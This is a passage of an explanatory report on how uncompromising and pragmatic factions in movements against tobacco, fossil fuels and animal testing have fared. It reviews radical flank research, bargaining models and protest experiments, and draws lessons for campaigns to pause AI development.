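# Uncompromising and pragmatic factions in movements against dangerous technology, and what their record means for AI pause advocacy

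## What do purists and pragmatists disagree about?

Campaigns against dangerous technologies and products (nuclear reactors, cigarettes, fossil fuels and, most recently, advanced AI) tend to divide over partial victories. Purists refuse a deal that falls short of the core demand or concedes something they believe is wrong. Pragmatists accept part of what they want, or work with opponents, to secure some gain now. For AI, the core demand is often a pause, meaning a halt to developing more powerful systems, usually by international agreement, until developers can show that the systems are safe. The dispute is much older than AI, and a cigarette law that the US Congress passed in 1965 illustrates it clearly.

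In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking was a health hazard. That June the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices deceptive advertising, announced that cigarette makers would have to print warnings on their packs from January 1965 and in their advertisements from July. According to the Cry Wolf Project's *Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965*, the warning was to state that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death."

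The industry's lobbyist, Earle Clements, was a former Senate majority whip and had been a trusted aide to Lyndon Johnson, by then president. Clements saw that some kind of label was coming. According to EBSCO's account, he urged the six big manufacturers to ask Congress for a label themselves, since elected politicians would write a gentler rule than appointed regulators. The National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation* adds that the industry reportedly agreed to a weak label on condition that nobody could regulate its advertising.

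Congress more or less gave them that. Packs would carry the milder statement that smoking "may be hazardous to your health," advertisements would carry no warning at all, and neither the FTC nor any state or city could ask for more. Such a clause is called preemption when it stops states or localities from passing their own, often stricter, rules; this one tied the hands of a federal agency too. (The device is still in use: a bipartisan AI draft in the House would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group has already objected that the plan does too little.)

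A pragmatic health advocate would have backed the 1965 cigarette labeling bill. Before 1964 no statute, ruling or court decision had required any warning on cigarettes, and the industry had already gotten the FTC's deadlines postponed. The bill put a label on every pack in the country and required the FTC to report every year on whether the label worked. The historian Allan Brandt, quoted in Jordan Friedman's article for History.com, calls the rules "very weak" but thinks they showed that politics could regulate a very powerful industry.

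A purist would have rejected the bill because it killed a stronger rule that the FTC had already written. The bill also conceded advertising to the companies, which were spending $200 million a year on radio and television alone by 1967. And it showed them that they could get Congress to preempt the agencies. Sarah Milov, another historian in Friedman's article, says this became their overall strategy. The FTC later studied the label and found "virtually no evidence" of any significant effect.

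The purist's position looks better in hindsight, though perhaps not by as much as it seems. The two camps could have agreed about everything else to do with smoking and still disagreed about what would have happened without the law. Milov explains the industry's strategy by arguing that Congress was friendlier to the industry than the agencies were. That is a good reason to prefer the FTC's rule, but an equally good reason to doubt that the rule would have survived.

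The people involved also did not divide neatly into purists and pragmatists. The Senate's version of the bill preempted the FTC for three years, and the House's version did so permanently. Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group, called the Senate version "at least tolerable" and urged Johnson to veto the House one, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. The FTC's own chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, opposed preemption in principle but supported a three-year moratorium. Negotiators from the two chambers settled on four years, the House approved the result by 286 votes to 103, and Johnson signed it without comment.

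### Agenda, tactics and terms

Arguments between the camps are often unproductive because people use the word "radical" to mean different things. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, found that scholars use three tests for whether a group is radical: how it acts, how much change it seeks, and a looser test that includes rhetoric, ideology and willingness to compromise. For advocates deciding what to do, these tests correspond to three separate disputes.

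Factions in these movements disagree about their agenda, their tactics and the terms they would accept. The dispute over the agenda is about what to demand, for example whether to seek a warning label or a ban on sales, or safety rules for reactors or no reactors. The dispute over tactics is about how to press for those demands. Scholars generally rank conventional politics as the mildest tactic, nonviolent direct action (sit-ins, strikes, blocked roads) as more radical, and violence as the most radical. The dispute over terms is about whom to deal with and what to give them in return. The words purist and pragmatist properly belong to this last dispute, because people can refuse a compromise only after someone has offered one.

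A group can sit at opposite ends on different disputes, and many do. Just Stop Oil, the British group whose members threw soup at famous paintings, wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas fields. That is a long way short of ending fossil fuels. It was also a deliberate choice: a spokesperson, James Skeet, said that the idea was "to aim for a winnable demand," according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Climate Activists Say They Will Stop Throwing Soup*. After the Labour government pledged to issue no new licences, the group declared success and wound down its protests. (Whether the soup had anything to do with the pledge is a separate matter, and Skeet's saying so does not settle it.)

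Insulate Britain went further in the same direction. Its members blocked roads to demand home insulation. Insulate Britain's *We have to keep going* lists two demands: full public funding to insulate all social housing by 2025, and a legally binding plan to retrofit every home in the country by 2030. Two architects' networks published a letter supporting these aims. But the group was uncompromising about its terms, and wanted the government to meet both demands before the protests stopped.

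Americans for Democratic Action shows the reverse. In 1965 it sought a warning on cigarettes through a press release, but it would rather have lost the whole bill than accept a permanent gag on the FTC. An advocate who seeks a worldwide halt to frontier AI through letters and meetings combines a radical agenda with mild tactics. Whether that person is a purist depends on what they do when a legislator offers them a reporting requirement.

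Advocates also distinguish an inside game, working through officials, experts and companies, from an outside game, putting public pressure on them. Either can serve moderate or radical demands, since a lobbyist can seek a total ban and a crowd can march for nothing more than a label. Clements, who lobbied for the cigarette companies, was exceptionally good at the inside game. He had a former colleague in the White House, and his daughter was the First Lady's social secretary.

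### How to judge a radical flank

A radical flank is a group within a movement whose demands or tactics are visibly more extreme than those of the other groups. In *Radical Flank Effects*, the sociologist Herbert Haines defines the term by how legitimate outside audiences consider a group's objectives, rhetoric and tactics, so the same organization can be a radical flank in one decade and mainstream in another. A radical flank effect is the change that such a group causes in the moderates' support, money or policy success. The effect is positive if the moderates gain, perhaps because they look reasonable by comparison, and negative if they lose, perhaps because the public lumps all the groups together.

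Purists and radical flanks overlap, but a group can be one without being the other. Just Stop Oil was a radical flank with a modest demand. A quiet professional association that will not endorse any bill containing a preemption clause is purist on that point but is not a radical flank. Most of the research concerns tactics. Chenoweth and Schock, for example, limited their study to armed groups operating alongside unarmed mass campaigns, to avoid confusing methods with goals. Such evidence bears on whether a movement should take up arms, and only indirectly on whether it should reject a bill.

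Even for a single flank, the question of whether it helped has at least six possible answers, because there are at least six things to measure and different people control them.

| Outcome | Who decides it |
|---|---|
| Support for the flank itself | The public |
| Support for the moderate groups | The public |
| Support for the policy | The public |
| Money | Donors and foundations |
| Laws passed | Legislators and the executive |
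| Laws that last | Later governments, regulators and courts |

The three kinds of public support can move separately, as Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. In one of their two experiments, people read about an invented animal rights group and then about a second, milder one. For some readers the first group held marches and teach-ins; for others it blocked traffic and doused streets and delivery trucks with animal blood. The radical tactics cut average support for the first group from 3.94 to 2.99 but raised support for the milder group, whose description never changed, from 5.01 to 5.25. They made no difference to support for the broader cause, including whether readers meant to eat less meat. Campaigners could therefore cite the same experiment as evidence that radical tactics backfire, work or do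 nothing, depending on which kind of support they consider.

Survey answers can also mislead when the question is how protest affects other people. YouGov polling that appears in The Week's *Insulate Britain* put favourable opinion of the group at 16% and unfavourable opinion at 53%, which is a fair measure of how people felt about it. YouGov also found that 64% of Britons thought this kind of action hindered the wider climate movement, but that figure measures people's beliefs about how others react. Simpson and colleagues' results suggest that such beliefs are sometimes wrong.

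Riots can also bring a movement more funding while losing it votes, since donors and voters are different audiences. Haines's research on the American civil rights movement found that moderate organizations received more funding after the rise of Black Power and the urban riots. Chenoweth and Schock object that this literature has often confused what they call process goals, such as funding and attention, which are useful along the way, with the final result. They contrast it with work by the political scientist Omar Wasow, who found that violent protest in the 1960s and 1970s did not win votes in white-majority politics, and that voters in nearby counties turned towards Republican candidates.

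Haines also looked at legislation. According to a review of Haines's book in Southern Changes, he counts the civil rights laws of the 1960s as positive flank effects because they answered old demands of the moderate organizations, such as integrated schools and a protected vote. His theory is that officials facing a choice between radical and moderate demands chose the moderate ones. This is plausible but much harder to test than a claim about budgets, because the moderates had been making those demands for years and other things were changing too.

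Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues propose in *When Are Social Protests Effective?* that any verdict on a protest should specify the type of action, the audience and the outcome. In their review, peaceful and conventional protest works best for mobilizing people who already sympathize, while disruptive protest seems to work better for moving resistant people towards policy concessions. However, their category of "policy change" includes both public support for a policy and its adoption, and a movement can have public support for decades without getting its policy adopted.

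A law can also pass and leave advocates worse placed than before. The 1965 act counts as a success if the aim was a federal statute on smoking, but as a setback if the aim was a warning in cigarette advertisements, because the act temporarily barred the FTC from requiring one. Impermanence can hurt or help advocates. A later government could drop Labour's pledge on oil licences, but the time limit on the FTC restriction was the feature of the cigarette deal that its critics had most reason to like.

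### Conviction, responsibility and rotten compromises

Behind the tactical disagreement is a moral one, whose best-known statement is the German sociologist Max Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, published in 1919. Weber distinguished an ethic of conviction ("ultimate ends" in the English translation) from an ethic of responsibility. Someone who follows the ethic of conviction does what is right and leaves the results to God or the world. Weber's example is a revolutionary trade unionist who is unmoved by proof that his action will strengthen reactionary forces and deepen the oppression of his own class, because he blames bad results on other people's stupidity. Someone who follows the ethic of responsibility must answer for the foreseeable results of their actions, including those that arise from people's ordinary failings.

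Weber's distinction between conviction and responsibility only partly matches the split between purists and pragmatists. Some purists do argue from conviction, but the purist who opposed the 1965 bill because it would block a better rule was predicting consequences, which is an argument from responsibility. A pragmatist, in turn, may act from a conviction that one must never refuse help to people who need it today. Weber himself thought the two ethics supplement each other. He suspected that nine in ten of those who proclaim pure conviction were "windbags," and he was moved by the mature person who feels responsible for consequences and still, at some point, says "Here I stand; I can do no other."

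The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit tries to locate that point in *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (2006). Margalit thinks we are torn about compromise because we hold two pictures of politics at once. In the economic picture, everything has a substitute, so everything is open to bargaining and a bad deal is merely a mistake. In the religious picture, some things are holy, and even bargaining over them is a betrayal. Margalit sees merit in both pictures and rules out only a narrow class of compromises, which he calls rotten. A rotten compromise is an agreement that establishes or maintains a political order with systematic cruelty and humiliation as permanent features, where humiliation means treating human beings as if they were not human.

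An agreement can also be rotten because of who the other party is. Margalit argues that the Munich agreement of 1938 was shameful because it was a pact with Hitler. If a decent German government had asked for the Sudetenland on grounds of self-determination, he says, the case might have been flawed but not shameful. So an advocate can object on moral grounds to what an agreement concedes without objecting to the party it is made with, or the reverse.

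Margalit's test case for the content of a compromise is the US Constitution, which recognized slavery, allowed the import of slaves until 1808 and required the return of those who escaped. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison called it "a covenant with death." James Madison had defended the import clause on pragmatist grounds, arguing that the trade could have gone on forever under the old arrangement. Margalit thinks this defense is not enough. In his view, the framers also needed to believe in good faith that the union would help end slavery within about a generation, because nobody may sacrifice the lives of one generation to improve those of the next.

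Even this rule, at the purist end of the argument, allows some weighing of consequences. Margalit first says that one must avoid a rotten compromise "come what may," but later in the same lecture admits that this is an overstatement, and that one may accept such a deal if, and only if, it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. A Commonweal review of Margalit's later book on the subject finds a similar ambiguity, since Margalit treats a deal with Stalin as more acceptable than one with Hitler.

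Margalit's definition is also so narrow that few bargains in technology politics come close to meeting it. Selling cigarettes kills people but does not deny their humanity, so by his definition the 1965 act could be a very bad compromise without being a rotten one. A campaigner who wants to call a labelling law or an AI licensing scheme rotten needs a different account of what makes a compromise rotten. Otherwise, the case for refusing the deal rests on a forecast that it will make a better one harder to get. Such forecasts can be checked against what happened to earlier movements that accepted or refused deals.

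## How could a radical flank help or harm moderates?

Some purists expect refusal to bring a better deal, and some pragmatists expect radicals to ruin the movement. Both assume some mechanism linking radicals' actions to the outcome, and scholars and campaigners have proposed at least eight. All are plausible, and several can operate at once in opposite directions, so it helps to know the condition under which each should work.

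### What the public notices

Psychologists call it a contrast effect when moderates look more reasonable beside radicals. Simpson and colleagues explain this as a change in the standard of comparison. Someone who has just read about activists throwing stones at cars finds people running a petition drive milder by comparison, identifies with them more and so supports them more. This requires the audience to have both groups in mind at about the same time and to recognize that they are separate.

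Outsiders must also notice the difference between radicals and moderates. In experiments by Simpson and colleagues, extreme demands, unlike extreme tactics, did little for the moderates. The researchers suspect that outsiders judge groups by their actions, since a blockade has visibly happened while a mission statement may only reflect how a group wants to be seen. If the result holds generally, a group that calls for a total ban in polite letters should produce hardly any contrast.

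The public may instead lump the two groups together, which is called an assimilation effect. Simpson and colleagues expect this effect to be stronger when more time passes between encounters with the two groups. A person who read about the stone-throwers last month and meets the petitioners today may remember only that climate activists throw stones. The effect should also be stronger when the groups are hard to tell apart, for instance because they share a name, a logo or a spokesperson.

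Radicals can also draw attention to the issue, which may help moderates even if nobody's opinion of them changes. Waging Nonviolence's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it*, whose author runs a research group that has studied Just Stop Oil, notes that small protests with placards are commonplace, whereas the soup thrown at a Van Gogh drew almost 50 million views on Twitter alone. But the attention has to go to the movement's issue. According to Chenoweth and Schock, Wasow found that more Americans named civil rights as the country's most important issue when nonviolent protest was more frequent, and more named law and order when violent protest was more frequent. So a protest can also lead the public to see the protesters as the problem. Attention presumably helps most when people already agree with a movement but rarely think about it.

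A dramatic campaign may also recruit a relatively small number of people who would never have joined a letter-writing group, and some of them will later prefer that kind of work. Waging Nonviolence reports that stated willingness to take part in climate action, such as lobbying officials or attending a legal protest, rose by only 1.7 percentage points around Just Stop Oil's April 2022 campaign. Recruitment also depends on the movement remaining safe and respectable enough for ordinary people to join. Chenoweth and Schock found that unarmed campaigns tended to have lower participation when armed groups operated beside them.

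Donors shift money to moderates when they want the cause to advance but do not want to pay for the radicals. This requires a moderate group that donors can tell apart from the radicals. Haines's figures for seven civil rights organizations fit this pattern. According to Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, outside income for the movement as a whole rose steeply in the 1960s, while the two most radical organizations received less after 1965. Morgan also notes that 46% of the income data is estimated or missing. However, donors who think that disruption is what produces concessions may decide that their money does more good with the radicals.

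### Bargaining leverage

A radical flank can also help moderates by putting pressure directly on the people the movement wants to influence, and public opinion may play little part. When the Rainforest Action Network organized protests and a boycott against the office supplier Staples over deforestation in Indonesia, Staples chose to cooperate with the Environmental Defense Fund, a more moderate group. The protesters put pressure on Staples to act but were hard to negotiate with. Staples could negotiate more easily with the Environmental Defense Fund, which might have given it little reason to act without the protests.

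This kind of leverage requires a target with the power to concede. *The Radical Flank Revisited*, which tells the Staples story, examines 778 applications to license hydroelectric plants in the United States between 1987 and 2019. Some opponents protested and others filed formal objections. Regulators eventually approve nearly every application, so the study measured how long approval took. The combination of protests and objections slowed approval where state officials had wide discretion, but was associated with faster approval where they had little.

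The proposed explanation is that officials with discretion are held responsible for their decisions and can end an embarrassing fight by satisfying the moderates, while officials without it can blame the legislature, whose members can easily dismiss the whole movement as extremist. The study measured discretion indirectly, by counting and weighting state laws that protect property owners from regulators, and such laws may reflect other things about a state. Still, this is one of the few attempts to test when a radical flank helps moderates and when it harms them.

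In theory, a radical flank can give moderates leverage even when it is unlikely to get what it asks for. Suppose a harsh law would cost an industry $100 million, and the industry thinks the law has a 5% chance of passing if it fights. Fighting then costs the industry $5 million on average, so it should accept any negotiated rule that costs it no more than that. In general, the most it should accept is pC, where p is its estimate of the probability that the law passes and C is what the law would cost it. If a radical campaign raises p to 15%, that limit rises to $15 million. The industry would still probably win the fight, but moderates can now get a rule up to three times as costly as before.

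The same campaign may also annoy legislators and make it harder to pass anything. If the weak rule had a 50% chance of passing, its expected value was 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The stronger rule is worth 15 times its own chance of passing, so it is a gain only if that chance stays above 2.5 / 15, or one in six. The cost of the harsh law cancels out, so if radicals triple the threat, moderates gain as long as their bill keeps more than a third of its original chance. That leaves a fairly large margin for backlash, but the margin shrinks quickly when the campaign achieves less. If the radicals raise p only from 5% to 6%, moderates lose once the bill's chance falls below about 42%.

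These numbers depend on several assumptions:

- The industry is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average cost. A company that fears for its survival would pay more than 15 to escape a 15% chance of losing 100.
- There are no other veto players, such as a president, a court or a second legislative chamber, whose separate consent the deal needs.
- The cost to the industry stands in for the good that the rule does. This is crude, since some cheap rules save many lives.
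- A failed bill is the end of the matter. If the harsh law kept its 15% chance after the moderate bill failed, the radicals' campaign would still have been worth something.

The agreement may also fall below the firm's ceiling. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a firm and a regulator bargaining over a cut in pollution, with legislation as the threat if they disagree. As in the example, the firm rejects any agreement that costs more than it expects legislation to cost. The regulator also has a minimum it will accept, which may be low because passing a law takes effort and the attempt may fail. The two can settle anywhere between these limits, depending on their bargaining power.

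The firm can also act before the bargaining starts. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a firm that voluntarily cuts some of its pollution leaves the regulator with less to gain from a law. The regulator then puts less effort into passing one, and p falls. If an agreement follows, the public ends up worse off because the voluntary cut has weakened the threat behind it. An industry that sees a radical flank growing therefore has a reason to announce modest measures early. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* treats the probability of the harsh law as the outcome of a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby, so the industry can also spend money on lobbying to offset what radicals add to p.

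### Leverage and veto

The example also assumes that the deal ends the threat, which is probably the assumption that matters most for purists. Suppose instead that the industry accepts a rule costing x, and the harsh law can still pass afterwards and replace it. If the deal lowers the chance of the harsh law from 15% to 5%, the highest cost the industry would accept falls from 15 to about 10.5, because 0.95x + 0.05 × 100 must be at most 15. If the deal leaves the chance at 15%, that limit is zero, because the industry would bear the cost of the rule and still face the same risk of the harsh law.

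Purists who will campaign just as hard after a deal as before it thus give the industry no reason to sign, unless somebody else can remove the threat. A legislature can do this with a preemption clause, which is presumably why the cigarette companies wanted one along with their label in 1965. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator does it by promising not to make further policy. The clause that purists most dislike may therefore be the industry's reason to accept a bill, and a bill without it would probably be weaker in other ways.

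Purists who hold out have leverage if they make opponents concede more. If they and the opponents together sink the bill, they have exercised a veto, though people often call that leverage too. Imagine a legislature of 100 in which 40 members support a moderate bill, 20 think it too weak and 40 oppose any regulation. The bill needs 51 votes. If the 20 purists vote no, it fails by 40 to 60, and the industry keeps the status quo without conceding anything. The US Senate's 1998 tobacco bill, which both the cigarette companies and some anti-smoking advocates opposed, may be an example.

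The 20 purists have bargaining power mainly over the moderates, who need their votes. If the purists would accept a somewhat stronger bill, they may well get one, and it would pass by 60 to 40. If they would accept nothing short of a ban, the moderates must either give up or find eleven votes among the industry's friends, who will want the bill weakened. In terms of the earlier example, leverage raises p, while a veto lowers the chance that any negotiated bill passes. One refusal can do both, and it is often hard to tell which effect was larger until years later, when it is clear whether a better law followed.

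Vetoing a bill is not always a mistake, since some purists believe it would block a stronger rule and want it to fail. But purists who want to use their opposition to win concessions make a mistake if they act as though no concession would be enough, because they have leverage only if some offer would win their support.

### Repression and lost allies

Radicals can also bring repression on the whole movement. Chenoweth and Schock explain why this is more likely when a flank turns violent. A government that beats peaceful protesters often loses support, but people tend to see the repression of violent groups as much more legitimate, and a violent flank makes it easier to call everyone in the movement violent. Governments sometimes call peaceful movements violent anyway, or send in provocateurs to create violence. The danger is greatest when the state is strong and the public is unlikely to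 object much to repression. Some scholars argue that armed groups have occasionally protected unarmed activists from attack, but that applies where the activists already face violence.

Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, a British campaign formed in 1999 to close Europe's largest animal-testing laboratory, gained leverage and then faced repression. Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The ‘Radical Flank Effect’* summarizes a study based on interviews with moderate activists and the laboratory's executives. Moderates held sit-ins and protests, while a covert wing attacked executives and sabotaged property. Many of the laboratory's business partners left, citing ethics, but the executives thought they were mainly afraid. Public approval fell, and the police went after the moderates, who were easier to find than the saboteurs. As the police crippled the campaign, it became less able to frighten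 companies, and the laboratory's partners began to return.

A radical flank can drive away a movement's allies even without police repression. Legislators, churches, unions and professional bodies lend a movement their reputations, and they may withdraw when the association becomes embarrassing. This should matter most to a movement that relies on working with officials, who will listen longer to a respected scientific society than to someone they have begun to regard as a crank. A radical flank may help moderates only up to a threshold. Research on the American anti-abortion movement, which Chenoweth and Schock cite, found that moderate organizations could benefit from the extreme rhetoric of others but had to distance themselves once the extremists used violence.

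Timing seems to matter as well. Robnett, Glasser and Trammell (2015) conclude in *Waves of Contention* that a radical flank does not help moderates before or at the peak of a protest wave if the state is repressing the protests heavily. They also conclude that, without heavy repression, moderates benefit from keeping their distance from radicals once the movement has won concessions or passed its peak.

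### Why moderates disavow radicals in public

This gives moderates reasons to denounce radicals who are helping them. Denouncing radicals shows the public that there are two groups, which people need to know before they can contrast them. It also reassures the moderates' allies and offers some protection from the police. McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015), in *Are You One of Those Women?*, found that open conflict within the Texas women's movement helped it win an equal legal rights amendment, because moderates who publicly distanced themselves from radicals could appeal to politicians.

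Opponents, by contrast, gain if the public believes that the moderates and the radicals are one organization. Simpson and colleagues think that convincing the public of this could cancel a positive flank effect or even reverse it. When some opponents of abortion burned down clinics, politicians used the arson to discredit groups such as the National Right to Life, according to *The Radical Flank Revisited*. The easiest technique is to demand that moderates condemn the radicals and then treat any hesitation as approval. In the Huntingdon campaign, the police directed their efforts at the moderates, who had distanced themselves from the sabotage without condemning it because they thought the movement had to look united to remain intimidating.

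Whether moderates can plausibly distance themselves from radicals may depend on how strong the radicals are. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper on the Israeli settler movement, argues that a weak radical flank makes the centre look moderate, while a strong one provokes a backlash and leaves the centre unable to deny responsibility. It finds that between 1990 and 1996, settlement in the West Bank expanded when the flank was weak and suffered when it was strong. The paper covers one movement in three periods, so the pattern could easily have other causes.

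Distancing themselves from radicals also weakens moderates in negotiations. Once they have convinced everyone that they have no influence over the radicals, they cannot promise that a concession will stop the blockades, and the most the industry will concede depends on that promise. Moderates also have reason to denounce a radical flank whether it helps or hurts them, so their denunciations are poor evidence of its effect.

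## What do experiments and surveys show about public support?

Moderates' denunciations of radicals are weak evidence about whether radicals help them, and so are case histories. Activists may turn to extreme tactics because the moderates are winning all the attention, or because the whole movement is failing, so the radicals may not have caused a rise or fall in the moderates' support. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning participants to read about either radicals or a milder group. Any difference in how people rate the moderates then comes from either the radicals or chance, and large samples reduce the role of chance. However, these experiments are artificial, because participants usually read a few paragraphs about invented activists and answer questions immediately afterwards.

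### Tactics and demands

Simpson and colleagues ran two experiments, with 2,772 participants in total, to separate the effects of radicals' tactics from those of their demands. In the climate experiment, 1,656 members of an online panel read about a group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years, others that it wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year. The group either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Each participant read one of the four combinations of goal and method. Everyone then read the same description of a milder group, Global Warming Warning, which lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and demonstrated peacefully.

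People who had just read about the stone-throwers rated their support for Global Warming Warning at 73.15 out of 100 on average, against 69.31 among people who had read about the marchers. They were also more willing to act on its behalf (53.13 against 48.88), for instance by signing a petition, and rated its tactics as less radical. Republicans, Democrats and independents reacted similarly.

The radicals' demands had little effect on support for the moderates. Averaged over the two kinds of tactics, the one-year deadline raised support for Global Warming Warning by about half a point out of 100, and the corresponding gain in the animal rights experiment was about 0.03 on a seven-point scale. Neither gain differs reliably from zero. But an extreme demand greatly reduced support for the group that made it. In the animal rights experiment, support for the radical group fell from 4.46 to 2.53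 when it wanted to end all use of animals instead of improving conditions on farms, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused.

The comparison slightly favors tactics over demands, though, because participants rated the violent tactics 46 points more radical than the peaceful ones, but the one-year deadline only 26 points more radical than the 15-year one. A weaker contrast should produce a weaker effect, so a more radical demand might have visibly helped the moderates.

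The gain from radical tactics is also small. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers vary), is about 0.14 in both of Simpson and colleagues' experiments. If we picked at random one person who had read about the stone-throwers and one who had read about the marchers, the first would support the moderates more strongly about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

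Simpson and colleagues concede that their method probably favours a contrast effect, because participants met the two groups in quick succession. They also found some evidence of assimilation. Part of the moderates' gain came from a belief that other people supported them, and once the researchers adjusted for that belief, the radical tactics had a slightly negative effect on the moderates. Nobody in either experiment read about the moderates alone, so the results show the effect of replacing a second peaceful group with a violent one, which is not quite the same as adding radicals to a movement that had none.

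### A second laboratory and a failed replication

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, tested the same idea independently, before Simpson and colleagues published. In one study, 485 British participants read an invented newspaper article about two groups protesting against a university's decision to serve less green food at its events. The larger group, PlanetVeg, demonstrated peacefully and emailed staff and students. The smaller group, SuperGreens, either acted similarly or harassed people who showed no interest in its petition and held a demonstration that injured a security guard. Support for PlanetVeg (willingness to join its protests, donate or share its posts) was 4.12 on a seven-point scale when SuperGreens was violent and 3.36 when it was not. This effect (d = 0.50) was more than three times as large as the one in Simpson and colleagues' experiments.

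The American study had different results. Its 455 participants read about two groups campaigning to ban fracking in a Utah county. In one version, the smaller group rioted, vandalized the mayor's house and destroyed company property. This raised support for the peaceful group only from 3.56 to 3.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Support for the radicals, however, was lower when the other group was peaceful (1.91) than when it was also violent (2.70). Dasch and colleagues suggest this may be because the American article described the two groups as former partners who had split over tactics.

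They also found that the moderates gained significantly among people who already sympathized with environmental causes. However, the direct test of whether sympathizers reacted differently from everyone else was not significant, which weakens this evidence. A contrast effect would make PlanetVeg seem less extreme when SuperGreens was violent, but readers in the British study thought it slightly more extreme and supported it more anyway. The study is therefore better evidence for the increase in support than for contrast, the usual explanation of it.

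In a student project, *Replication of The Radical Flank*, Kane (2025) reran the catering experiment with 127 Americans. Readers noticed that SuperGreens was violent, but their support for PlanetVeg barely differed from that of the comparison group (d = 0.03). Kane points out that the new sample was less conservative and had fewer women than the original, that one group had more graduates by chance, and that some participants may not have read carefully. Another difference is that the original participants were British.

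Sample size is probably the most important difference. Kane recruited enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.50, the size that Dasch and colleagues had reported. That sample gives a margin of error of about 0.35 either way, so the replication is decent evidence against an effect of 0.50 but is consistent with one of 0.14. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 would require about 1,600 participants. If the smaller figure is right, many studies in this field are too small to detect the effect reliably, and small studies that do detect it will tend to exaggerate it.

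### The M25 survey

In November 2022 Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway that circles London. Ostarek and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative panel of 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established and much milder organization, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund, which pays for climate protest, estimates that the rise amounts to 2.02 million more supporters. Increased identification with Friends of the Earth was associated with greater awareness of Just Stop Oil.

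This association is weak evidence of cause and effect. The survey had no comparison group of Britons who had heard nothing about the blockade, so something else that happened during those two weeks could explain the change. The annual UN climate summit, for example, took place in Egypt that month. The link with awareness could also have another cause, since someone who started to follow climate news more closely would have heard more about both organizations. Answering questions about Friends of the Earth in the first survey may also have made people warmer towards it in the second.

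The rise is also modest. Two separate polls of this size could differ by 3.3 points through sampling error alone, although asking the same people twice reduces that error. The survey has the advantage of realism, because its respondents knew both groups by name and had seen whatever newspapers and their friends said about the blockade. It is reasonable evidence that a week of highly unpopular disruption did not quickly and seriously damage a moderate organization.

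Studies of unplanned events elsewhere have found both lower and higher support. Dasch and colleagues cite Muñoz and Anduiza's finding that an unexpected riot during anti-austerity protests in Barcelona reduced support for the movement. They also cite research suggesting that conservatives living near a mixture of peaceful and violent Black Lives Matter protests in 2020 were more supportive of the protesters' main policy goals.

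### Larger studies that found no gain

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* provides the strongest evidence against a positive radical flank effect. It reports a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 people in France. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, and a control group provided the baseline. The more extreme the action, the more support the activists lost. The experiment found no evidence that extreme protest raised support for a more moderate climate group.

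Chance is unlikely to explain why this study's result differs from Simpson and colleagues' results. If the researchers divided participants evenly among the five conditions, each had about 1,600 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.14 more than nine times in ten. The French may react differently from Americans, or the effect may depend on details of the procedure, such as how vividly participants can compare the two groups.

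Another preregistered experiment suggests that it may matter whether the groups are real. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, showed 1,698 German residents a news report about climate activists outside the transport ministry in Berlin. Depending on the version, the activists demonstrated in a park, blocked the road next to it, or blocked the road and were attacked by a driver. Average support for the action on an 11-point scale was 8.0 for the protest in the park, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with the attack. Feelings towards climate activists in general did not change, and neither did feelings towards Fridays for Future, the school strike movement and the moderate group one would most expect to benefit.

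The American studies used invented groups that participants knew nothing about, but by June 2023 Germans already had firm ideas about climate activists who glued themselves to roads. Among people who read about the protest in the park, 23% later said that the activists had blocked the street. In effect, all three groups of participants had a radical flank in mind before the experiment began. The study shows that one more blockade made no difference to how participants saw Fridays for Future, but not how Germans would see it if nobody had ever blocked a road. Joly and colleagues suspect that their short report could not displace images from years of news coverage. Their sample, recruited through social media and an email list, was also two-thirds male and further to the left than the country as a whole.

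*They're going too far* reports a preregistered Austrian experiment that could reconcile some of these results. Its 1,407 participants were adults who were not activists, representative of the population by age, gender and region. A radical flank raised support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions instead of endorsing them. Respondents saw moderates who distanced themselves as less radical and identified with them more.

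The result fits the argument that the public must see two groups before it can compare them. It does not show that moderates must denounce radicals every time, because the researchers contrasted distancing with endorsement, and silence lies somewhere between. Simpson and colleagues' moderates said nothing about the radicals and still gained a little support. The safer reading is that moderates lose the benefit if they endorse a radical flank, which is bad news for a movement whose moderates value public unity.

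### Support for the activists and support for the cause

In nearly every study, extreme tactics make the people who use them less popular. The tactics that attract publicity also put people off, a problem usually called the activist's dilemma, the name Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff gave it in a 2020 article. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, an earlier version of that work, describes three experiments on protests for animal rights, for Black Lives Matter and against Donald Trump. Extreme tactics reduced support for the cause because readers identified less with the movement.

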